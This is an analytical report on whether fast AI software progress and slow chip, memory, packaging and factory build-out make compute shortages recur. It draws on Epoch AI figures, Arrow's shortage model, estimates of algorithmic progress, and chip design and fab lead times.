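# Whether AI Progress Outpacing Chip Production Makes Repeated Compute Shortages Likely

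## What the argument claims and what counts as a shortage

A compute shortage is a period when buyers of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) cannot get as much as they want at the going price, or when the price climbs sharply because supply cannot respond. Many people in the chip and AI industries expect shortages to persist or recur. Their usual reason is that AI software changes within months, while a new chip takes years to design and a new chip factory takes years to build. The argument relies on a premise that its proponents seldom state, and whether its conclusion is true depends on what counts as a shortage.

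### Accelerators and their market

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large arrays of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. AMD, Amazon, Huawei and Google also design accelerators. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, because of its in-house chips, called TPUs. Most of these firms rely on other companies to manufacture their chips, chiefly the Taiwanese company TSMC.

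An accelerator has three main inputs. Logic does the calculations, and TSMC etches it onto silicon discs called wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, sits in stacks beside the logic and feeds it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two into a working accelerator, and TSMC calls its version CoWoS. A manufacturer that runs out of any one of these inputs cannot finish the accelerator.

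Few users of AI buy AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Compute here means accelerators that are installed, powered and connected to a network. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly rents its compute under long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and smaller customers can rent a single GPU by the hour. Epoch AI believes the leading laboratories hold less than half of all AI compute.

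AI needs chips both to train models and to run them. Training a model can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months, and every question a user then asks takes more computing. If ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to a hundred times the compute, the compute researcher Lennart Heim said in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Memory adds to the demand for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In compact form these fill 500 gigabytes, and the chips must read them from memory again for each step of an answer. The calculation assumes that 72 accelerators in one rack answer many users in the same pass, so that the users share each read. Under its idealised assumptions, each added user makes the rack more productive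 until it serves about 870 at once. Beyond that, the rack's arithmetic capacity is fully used, and more users need more racks. By January 2026 the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents (accelerators of every kind, counted in units of one Nvidia H100), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

### The argument and its missing premise

Michael Dell, whose company sells servers, gave the argument a very compact form at an investors' conference in September 2026. The models had gone from basic language models to reasoning to agents "well within the time frame required to build a new semiconductor fab" (a fab is a chip factory), and the result was a "structural shortage", as Burke reported in *Dell CEO Michael Dell* (2026). Written out in full, the argument runs:

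1. AI software advances faster than hardware.
2. Chip design and manufacturing capacity take years to respond to a change in demand.
3. Advances in software raise the demand for chips.
4. Suppliers cannot foresee these rises well enough to build ahead of them.
5. Therefore, shortages of compute recur.

In that sentence, Dell states the first two premises and assumes the third, but omits the fourth, which the conclusion needs. If demand for chips tripled every year, everybody knew it would keep doing so, and a factory took three years to build, manufacturers would start today on factories for 27 times today's demand, and the factories would open on time. Similarly, Christmas trees take most of a decade to grow and nearly all the demand for them falls in one month, but growers can plan for it because they know when it will come.

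Perhaps nobody could build 27 times today's capacity in three years, even with a forecast. If so, compute would be predictably tight all the time and its price would rise to match, which is a different conclusion from the claim that shortages recur.

So much of the argument depends on premise 4, and there is decent evidence for it on both sides of the market. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about spending $52–56 billion in 2026 on capacity that would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. He had spent months asking customers, and their customers, whether their demand was real. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* traces the shortage of early 2026 to the company's earlier caution, which led it to cut capital spending in 2023 and again in 2024, just after the release of ChatGPT.

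Buyers face the same difficulty. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained it to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the company would have to reserve the compute a year or two in advance. If it did so and revenue came to $800 billion instead, it would go bankrupt. Anthropic therefore buys less than it would need if the trend held. Amodei called this a "hellish demand prediction problem". Industry sentiment is no better guide. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, found laboratories worried that they had bought too little, a few months after talk of a bubble.

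These examples show both ignorance and caution, and the argument depends on both. Ignorance alone would lead suppliers to build too much about as often as too little. Caution makes shortage the more likely error, because a chip factory without customers can ruin its owner, while a missed sale does much less harm. But this tilt isn't inevitable. Amodei also complained that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet" before committing sums like $100 billion, and buyers like that can produce a glut.

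### Who makes the argument

Most of the people who make this argument sell something that a shortage makes more valuable. Dell told the same investors that his company tends to do better than its rivals when supply is tight. According to Martin's *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (2026), Nvidia, the main seller of accelerators, has indicated that production could fall about $100 billion short of what its customers need in 2027. *The Great Divergence*, by Chang of the chip designer MediaTek, contrasts demand for AI compute, which it says doubles every four to five months, with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It then recommends the kind of custom chips that MediaTek designs. *Future of Infrastructure and Hardware* (2025), from the venture capital firm Mayfield, quotes Faraj Aalaei, head of the start-up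 Cognichip, saying that "chips take too damn long to design", and presents the bottlenecks as an opportunity for founders.

Dell and Nvidia may be right despite their stake in the argument, since they see orders that outsiders don't. But that stake is a reason to look for versions from people with less to gain, and the best of these is Epoch AI's. Its researchers estimated that the supply of AI output was growing 3.4 times a year and demand roughly ten times, and concluded that a crunch was probably near. They also called the estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind that demand are. The consultancy Bain, which advises companies on such investments, is unusual in also warning of the opposite danger. Bain's *Technology Report* (2025) describes AI's demand for compute as growing at more than twice the rate of Moore's law, but warns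 that a company that builds for that trend could be left with "catastrophic" unused capacity if the trend slows.

Few of these people claim that shortages *recur*. Dell expects one shortage that gets worse in 2027, and Epoch AI's researchers expect one crunch. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, comes closest in *The AI Bullwhip*, which describes scarcity moving in waves from GPUs to memory to other parts of the data centre.

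### The simple version, with numbers

An online calculator from Stanford turns the comparison of speeds into arithmetic. The user sets yearly growth rates for four kinds of supply and for demand. The defaults are 45% for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth, 15% for energy, 35% for networks and 310% for demand. Supply as a whole grows only as fast as its slowest part, so:

gap = min(45, 28, 15, 35) − 310 = 15 − 310 = −295 percentage points

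A negative gap means that demand exceeds supply and prices rise. The rule of the slowest part is a sensible first approximation, and the calculator's makers call it "a pedagogical toy, not a forecasting model". But the rule fails in some places, and less careful versions of the argument fail there too.

The calculator compares the growth rates of supply and demand but not their levels, so a market with plenty of idle machines could have a gap of −295 and no shortage for some time. It also leaves out the effect of higher prices on demand. At the default rates, demand would outgrow supply about 45-fold in three years, yet the page defines demand as computation *consumed*, which can't exceed the computation machines perform. The default supply growth of 15% a year is also hard to reconcile with Emberson's estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that total capacity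 has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even in the scenario where demand growth slows to 100% a year and supply "might actually catch up", the default supply growth leaves a gap of −85.

Constant growth rates produce a single shortage that widens forever, which is the main problem with using them to predict repeated shortages. The makers concede that "real progress is lumpy", and any recurrence would have to come from that unevenness, which a yearly average smooths away.

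### Defining a shortage

*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) defines a shortage as the amount by which demand exceeds supply at the current price, X = D − S. A shortage takes the form of unfilled orders, and a negative X is a surplus. Sellers respond to a shortage by raising the price gradually, at the rate dp/dt = kX, where k is the speed at which they react.

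Now suppose that demand in a single market grows by *e* units a year at any given price. Each extra dollar on the price closes the gap by *m* units, because buyers want less and sellers offer more, and the price rises by *k* dollars a year for each unit of shortage. The shortage then climbs towards e/(km) and stays there, while the price rises by e/m dollars a year. As an invented example, suppose demand grows by 100,000 GPUs a year, an extra dollar on the hourly rental rate closes the gap by 50,000, and owners raise the rate by ten cents a year for every thousand GPUs they are short. The shortage settles at 20,000 GPUs and the rate climbs by $2 a year. If owners raise the rate twice as fast for a given shortage, the shortage settles at 10,000, but the rate still climbs by $2 a year.

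A shortage can therefore persist while prices rise, so it makes sense to look for both signs. But Arrow's model gives the argument only limited support. Shortages occur in the model because prices adjust slowly, while supply responds to price at once, and steady growth in demand produces a single unbroken shortage. Repeated shortages require demand to come in bursts or supply to overshoot.

Shortage also differs from scarcity. All compute is scarce, because people would use more of it if it were free. *Shortages and the Sellers' Market* reserves the word "shortage" for cases where people with a legitimate claim and the money to pay still cannot get what they want. A permanently high price indicates scarcity. A surplus exists when installed or ordered compute exceeds what buyers want at the going price, so that prices fall or machines sit idle.

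Claude's usage limits in March 2026 test the definition of a shortage. Heavy users found they were reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic said that sessions would use up the limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some third-party tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Heim took this to mean that the laboratories preferred limits to higher prices. Haddock and McChesney (1994) argue in *Why Do Firms Contrive Shortages?* that a firm facing a temporary surge in demand can earn more in the long run by rationing its loyal customers than by charging them more, and that such a firm will try to prevent resale.

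This case mostly counts as a shortage, because subscribers could not get as much use as they wanted at the going price. But a flat monthly fee makes each extra question free to the customer, so a provider would need some limit even with compute to spare. The tightening of the limits for the same fee, and at the busiest hours, points to a shortage. Refusing customers who pay for each unit of use would be stronger evidence.

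In the other case, every GPU is rented at twice last year's price, and anyone who pays that price gets one. By Arrow's definition there is no shortage, because every order is filled. LPE Project's *The Hidden Shortages of the Market Economy* argues instead that the shortage remains at the higher price, and the goods go to those most willing to pay. This report counts the year in which the price doubled as a shortage if it doubled because supply could not respond. If the price then stays at the new level for another year and buyers can get what they want at it, the report counts compute as expensive but no longer in shortage.

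Full occupancy proves little by itself, since owners can always fill their machines by charging less. The better evidence is a rising price for the same old machine. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, reported exactly that in March 2026 for Nvidia's Hopper chips, by then almost two generations old. They had also asked every small cloud provider they knew for a modest cluster and found none available, so both signs were present at once. (Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells models of the chip supply chain.)

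A customer who hits a usage limit cannot tell whether the provider lacks chips or lacks powered buildings to put them in. The difference matters to the argument because premise 2 is about chips. If accelerators sit in warehouses for lack of electricity, there is a shortage of compute but not of chips, and slow chip production is not the cause. In early 2026 Wei's customers told him that silicon was the bottleneck, whereas in the Stanford defaults it is energy.

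### What "recurring" has to mean

Shortages count as repeated only if supply eases between them, meaning that buyers can get compute at the going price and that price is flat or falling. Without this condition, a single ten-year shortage could pass for a series and confirm the claim. By the same test, Tunguz's waves are one long shortage with a changing cause if memory runs short just as GPUs become plentiful, without any increase in the usable compute customers can get.

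The claim also needs a deadline, or a shortage in the distant future could still confirm it. Wei's figure of two to three years for a new factory suggests a deadline of about a decade, because if slow supply is the cause, another shortage should occur within a few such periods. A fall in rental prices would not refute the claim, since it requires prices to stop rising at some point. It would count against the claim if prices never eased during the decade, or if they eased and no new shortage followed.

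## How the pace of AI software compares with Moore's law

The first premise of the shortage argument is that AI software advances faster than hardware, and its proponents usually use Moore's law to measure hardware progress. Estimates of software progress range from about 1.1 to 60 times a year. Most exceed Moore's law, but the lowest fall short of it. A bigger problem for the argument is that the supply of compute has grown much faster than Moore's law, which describes only how many transistors engineers can fit on a chip. Supply has grown faster because companies also make more chips.

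### What Moore measured

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that the cost per component was lowest with 50 components on a chip. Adding components made each one cheaper up to that point, but beyond it so many chips came out faulty that the cost per component rose again. The lowest-cost number of components had doubled roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based the forecast on a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

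The forecast came true. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, predicted that growth would slow to one doubling every two years. He wrote that chips had become larger, but that much of the earlier gain came from packing components more tightly. Lines were about 25 micrometres wide on the first integrated circuits in 1961 and 5 micrometres wide on a 1975 chip.

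Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's speed or price. WikiChip notes that people often misread it as a law about performance or clock speed.

Converting doubling times into yearly growth makes Moore's law easier to compare with other trends. Something that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) a year, so doubling every two years means growing by a factor of 2^(1/2) = 1.41, or 41%, a year. A popular version of the law, with a doubling every 18 months, gives a factor of 1.59. A yearly growth factor of g corresponds to a doubling time of T = ln 2 / ln g years, so something that triples every year doubles in about seven and a half months.

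### Better chips and more chips

Buyers care less about transistors than about price-performance, the computing power they get per dollar, and by this measure AI chips still improve at about the pace of Moore's law. Their price-performance has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66 that includes Moore's 1.41. Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers had paid, in constant 2025 dollars. Growth has been similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but does about 200 times as much computing. That is about 37 times as much computing per dollar, or growth of roughly 1.5 times a year.

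AI chips improve in steps. From early 2023 to mid-2024, their price-performance grew by only 6% a year, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In a comparison with software, hardware progress would therefore have looked close to zero in mid-2024 and unusually fast a year later. The measure also depends on the seller's profit. Nvidia's chips are counted at the price customers pay, while Google's and Amazon's are counted at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, so price-performance can change even when the technology does not.

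Quarterly sales of new computing power grow faster. Epoch AI estimates that they have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly 6 times a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. The world's installed stock of AI compute grew faster than sales, tripling in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, because it was still small compared with the new chips arriving. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth rate will gradually approach the same figure.

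Frontier training compute, the computation used to train the most demanding models, has grown fastest of all. According to Epoch AI, it has multiplied by about 5 each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips, and the cost of training multiplied by 3.5 each year. The growth in training compute is closer to a measure of demand than of supply. It also exceeds the growth of the world's total compute, so the largest training runs have taken a rising share of the total, which can't continue indefinitely.

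### The price of a fixed test score

Progress in AI software can be measured by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied it using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They took the cheapest provider's price for each model and multiplied it by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and wrote during a test. The token count matters because newer models that reason at length may cost less per token but more per answer.

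They used three tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). The science test supplied the most data, 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench supplied only 21 prices for 19 models. For each test they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since those are the ones a cost-conscious buyer would choose.

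The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science test, 11.7 on the mathematics test and 4.7 on SWE-bench. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year. The 90% interval for SWE-bench runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data for that test are compatible with no fall.

Prices can fall because providers accept smaller profits, because hardware gets cheaper or because the software needs less computing. To remove the effect of profits, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Providers of these models can't charge much more than the GPUs cost them, because a rival would undercut them. For these models, the price on the science test fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. The researchers divided this by the yearly fall in hardware costs, which they put at a factor of 1.43, and got 3.2. The same steps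 gave 3.3 on the mathematics test. They based their estimate of about 3 times a year for algorithms on these results, and they count better training data as part of algorithms.

The hardware adjustment contains a small error that hardly affects the result. It relies on an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1/0.7 = 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 would give 3.5, and dividing by Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49 would give 3.1.

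The choice of models matters much more. When the researchers included every open-weight model, the annual fall in prices on the science test shrank from a factor of 4.6 to 1.2, less than cheaper hardware alone would produce. They argue that developers build many models for other purposes, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means the figure of 3 times a year describes the best bargains. Prices also fell faster for better models, by a factor of 31 a year among the highest scores on the science test, compared with 1.7 among the lowest.

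The method corrects for the price of buying chips but not for the price of renting them, a weakness that bears directly on shortages. If a surplus of GPUs lowered rental rates, running a model would become cheaper, and the method would count the saving as algorithmic progress.

### Why estimates of software progress disagree

The estimate of 3 times a year from *The Price of Progress* is for the cost of running a finished model, while most other estimates are for the compute needed to train one. Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the best known of these, found that the training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The two figures are close, but they measure different things and could easily have been very different.

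Researchers usually estimate training efficiency by measuring how much capabilities improved, subtracting the part explained by growth in training compute, and attributing the rest to algorithms. The estimate therefore also includes the effects of any other factors they left out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists estimate technical progress.

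*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls once somebody has reached it. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 into levels by their average score on ten tests. At each level, he fitted a line through the models that had used less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 a year at one level and about 30,000 at another, with the other levels in between. The median was 16, and a weighted average of the logarithms gave 57, which Scher rounded to 60.

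That average depends heavily on the level with the slope of 30,000, whose line covers less than seven months. Without that level, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, the average drops from 57 to about 25. A commenter objected that two of the models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made later models look like great advances. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44, with the median unchanged at 16. The commenter accepted that the two models were not the main cause, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall for the following year. The median therefore looks fairly solid, unlike the 60 in the title.

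Even the median reflects developers catching up with the leaders rather than the leaders themselves. A developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Somebody has to train the larger model first, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute this takes. The speed of catch-up is therefore weak evidence of how much compute the leading laboratories need.

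Better data explain another part of the measured progress, and perhaps most of it. Developers have moved from raw web text to material that resembles the tasks they care about, which raises their test scores. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, suggests that Llama 2 probably still beats Qwen3, a much newer model, at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, an ability nobody tests.

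Ho's work implied that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period, and found that these inventions accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. Inventions they found in other studies accounted for a further factor of less than 10. Much of the remainder came from gains that grow with the size of the training run.

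The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, in very small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If that pattern holds up to the size of a large modern run, the total gain exceeds 20,000 times, although this extends the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. A developer who adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would have appeared to make steady algorithmic progress for years, even with no new algorithms.

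By two estimates, AI software improves more slowly than Moore's law once gains that depend on scale are excluded. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the remaining improvement was about 2.6 times from 2012 to 2023, or 1.09 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that improvements to the core learning method since the transformer add up to less than 10 times since 2018, or about 30% a year.

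The same essay disputes a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that algorithmic progress is about 4-fold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. The essay suggests that this guess may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that they spend more time waiting for each other, and rewrites its software to restore the old level of use. The rewrite takes ingenuity, but anyone who counts the extra chips at full value has already included its benefit.

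As a check, the essay compares the training costs of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and nanochat, a small model that matches it. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. The essay roughly splits this drop into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from tuning the software to the machines and 8 from better data. The last three multiply to 100, or 1.9 times a year.

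The broad estimates are mostly the right ones to use for the shortage argument, because a customer who needs less compute needs fewer chips, whether the saving came from a better algorithm or better data. Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the 3.2 from *The Price of Progress*, and gets 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Anson Ho's best guess for training, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Both ranges are above the 1.49 for chips, so premise 1 is probably true in this broad sense.

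Gains that depend on scale are an exception, because a developer gets them only by using more compute. To that extent, software progress results from hardware growth and can't be said to outrun it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that compute at the frontier had grown nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared algorithmic improvements had made its use only 7.5 times more efficient. Developers may have found large-scale methods because they expected ever more compute, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests. In a long shortage, they might look for methods that work well in small runs instead.

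### Two years of compounding

Small differences in yearly rates become large over a chip generation, which is taken here as two years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 1.41× | 24 months | 2× |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months | 2.2× |
| New computing power sold | 2.5× | 9 months | 6.3× |
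| Efficiency of running models | 3× | 8 months | 9× |
| Frontier training compute | 5× | 5 months | 25× |
| Catch-up training efficiency (median) | 16× | 3 months | 256× |

If a company pays $1,000 a day to have an AI model sort its customers' letters, the same work at the same quality would cost about $50 a day two years later. Better chips would cut the cost by a factor of 2.2 and better software by a factor of 9, or about 20 together. If software did not improve and chips improved only at the pace of Moore's law, the work would cost $500 a day.

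The chips sold each quarter have 6.3 times the computing power of those sold two years earlier, and sorting a letter now takes a ninth of the computing. The new chips can therefore sort about 56 times as many letters. To use them fully, customers would need 56 times as much work of this kind, which means demand growing 7.5-fold each year. Faster software lets existing chips do more, so by itself it makes a shortage less likely. The argument holds only if demand grows by even more in response, which is premise 3.

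Demand might do so, because many customers will want better quality two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew larger and reasoned for longer. A company that always used the best model would pay at least 9 times as much for the same number of tasks after two years. The price of a fixed score fell quickly among the same models over the same years.

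### Why beating Moore's law does not show a shortage

Moore's law describes the improvement of each chip, but the supply of compute also grows when companies make more chips. Software improving 9 times while chips improve twofold therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a shortage. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in computing power per dollar at 1.5 times a year and growth in hardware investment at 2.5 times a year, which together make total compute grow almost 4 times a year.

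Epoch AI's quarterly figures show that the computing power of AI chips sold grew sixfold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, almost entirely because buyers spent more. Quarterly spending rose from about $3.8 billion to about $22.4 billion in constant dollars, while computing power per dollar rose by only about 3%.

Better chips have since overtaken extra spending as the larger source of growth. During 2025, they multiplied the quarterly total by about 1.8, while extra spending multiplied it by about 1.6. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, however, extra spending contributed far more, multiplying the total by about 16, compared with about 2.5 for better chips.

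Extra spending doesn't translate exactly into extra chips, because newer chips cost more. Shipments are a more direct measure. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each chip was only about 20% more powerful on average, so most of the growth came from the number of chips. Growth in computing power can also understate growth in the useful work chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

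This changes how to read Bain's and Chang's comparisons with Moore's law. If Bain's "more than twice" the rate of Moore's law means that demand doubles every year instead of every two, demand grows more slowly than the amount of new compute sold, which grows 2.5 times a year. Demand may more than double each year, but the comparison alone is compatible with a surplus.

Chang's contrast holds up better. Demand that doubles every four to five months grows by a factor of 5.3 to 8 a year. It outgrows Moore's law by a factor of about 4 to 6 each year, and the compute sold by a factor of about 2 to 3. If the demand figure is right, even the smaller gap is enough to cause a severe shortage within a year or two. But the figure is close to the growth rate of frontier training runs, and if Chang derived it from those, it overstates the growth of total demand.

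## How long it takes to design a chip and add capacity to make it

Premise 2 of the shortage argument, that chip design and manufacturing capacity take years to respond to a change in demand, combines delays of very different lengths. A factory with spare capacity can turn an order into finished accelerators in about six months. A new chip takes two to three years from the start of design to the first working systems, and a new chip factory takes three to five years. Factory capacity largely determines how many accelerators there are, while design time matters more for how well they suit current software.

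### From specification to tape-out

Engineers first specify what the chip must do, such as which number formats it handles and how fast it reads memory. They then write its logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between circuits. Verification engineers simulate this code to look for bugs. Layout engineers decide where to place each block of transistors and how to wire the blocks together. Finally, the team sends the design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

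Developing a custom chip typically takes 18 months to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years for the most advanced chips. Verification is the biggest part of the work, taking up roughly half of project time according to the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people in the industry by Siemens EDA, which sells verification software.

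The fastest recent example is Jalapeño, an accelerator that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom to run finished models. OpenAI (2026) said the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was the fastest such cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip. But *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a figure of about 16 months, counting from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the tape-out in November 2025.

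The total time depends even more on where the count ends. The summary at the top of OpenAI's announcement gives nine months "from design to production", but tape-out is only the start of manufacturing. In August 2026 OpenAI had engineering samples and a revised version in the factory. It expected a limited number of Jalapeño systems to be in place by the end of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027, about three and a half years after the hiring began.

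### Test silicon and respins

After tape-out, the factory makes a small number of chips and engineers test them. Jalapeño's first tests came about six months after tape-out. If engineers find a serious fault, they correct the design and tape out again, which is called a respin. A respin usually adds months, although one that changes only the wiring can use wafers the factory has already partly finished.

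Few chip designs are ready for production at the first attempt. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75% ran late. Harry Foster of Siemens EDA, which runs the survey, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that historically about 30% of projects succeeded with their first silicon and two-thirds ran late. Siemens EDA reported that first-silicon success had fallen to 5% by 2026 and that most projects were still behind schedule.

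The decline is probably real, but the exact figures are less certain. The 2026 result comes from 320 people describing their own projects, so 5% is about 16 people. Siemens EDA also changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are less reliable than the comparison between 2024 and 2026. A respin doesn't necessarily mean the first version was useless. Jalapeño's first version ran large models well, and the revision improves its performance per watt by about 25%.

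Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that the hardest faults now arise where hardware and software meet. A product can fail under real workloads even if each block of its chip passes its own tests. The 2024 decline in first-silicon success was especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the big cloud providers, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Several of these companies hope that designing their own chips will reduce their dependence on Nvidia.

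### Making a batch in an existing factory

Once a design works, the factory can make more chips without repeating the design work. It builds each chip layer by layer, depositing material, printing a pattern and etching it, and wafers often wait for machines between steps. Wang cites a 2021 industry estimate that making a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks with the advanced processes that accelerators need.

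Epoch AI assumes that it takes about another 10 weeks to turn a finished wafer into a shipped accelerator. Testing and cutting up the wafer takes one to four weeks. Packaging, final assembly and testing then take about eight weeks, if the HBM has arrived. Including wafer processing, the total is 24 to 30 weeks. Manufacturers then have to build the accelerators into servers and racks, which must be installed in a building with enough power.

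### Adding factories and data centres

If existing factories are full, more orders don't produce more chips. TSMC's chief executive says a new factory takes two to three years to build. Estimates of three to five years usually include planning and permits before construction and the slow increase to full output afterwards.

Packaging capacity can grow faster. Epoch AI's figures, taken from industry reports, put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times as much. They show it reaching 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. The figures don't include when TSMC ordered each line, but capacity had more than doubled by the end of 2024. If the AI boom of 2023 prompted the expansion, TSMC had new lines running in under two years.

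Growth in memory production is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, but some of that increase may reflect higher prices. Memory makers can convert existing lines from ordinary memory to HBM faster than they can build a new factory, which takes years, as it does for logic chips.

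According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws roughly as much power as a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Connecting to the grid can take longer than construction, so some operators install gas turbines on site, as at Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chip output can grow quickly despite long lead times. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 72,000 wafers from its 3-nanometre process in early 2024 and 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Some of these wafers became phone chips. Output rose more than fivefold in less time than it takes to plan, build and equip a factory because TSMC had made the main decisions years before.

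The lead time matters when demand differs from what suppliers expected. If demand jumps in 2027, it will mostly have to be met by factories that companies chose to build between 2022 and 2024, when TSMC twice cut its capital spending. Supply therefore responds slowly to surprises, as Premise 2 claims, but this doesn't show that supply grows slowly.

### From decision to running server

If a company decides in January 2027 that it wants more compute, how long it waits depends on what has to be designed or built first. The table includes two months for building, shipping and installing the servers. For a new chip, it adds ten months to the typical design time of 18 to 24 months, based on the time between Nvidia's Rubin taping out in October 2025 and the first systems shipping in August 2026.

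| What has to be new | Time until servers run | Servers running by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: existing chip, factory and data centre with room to spare | 7–9 months | August to October 2027 |
| Data centre | about 25 months | Early 2029 |
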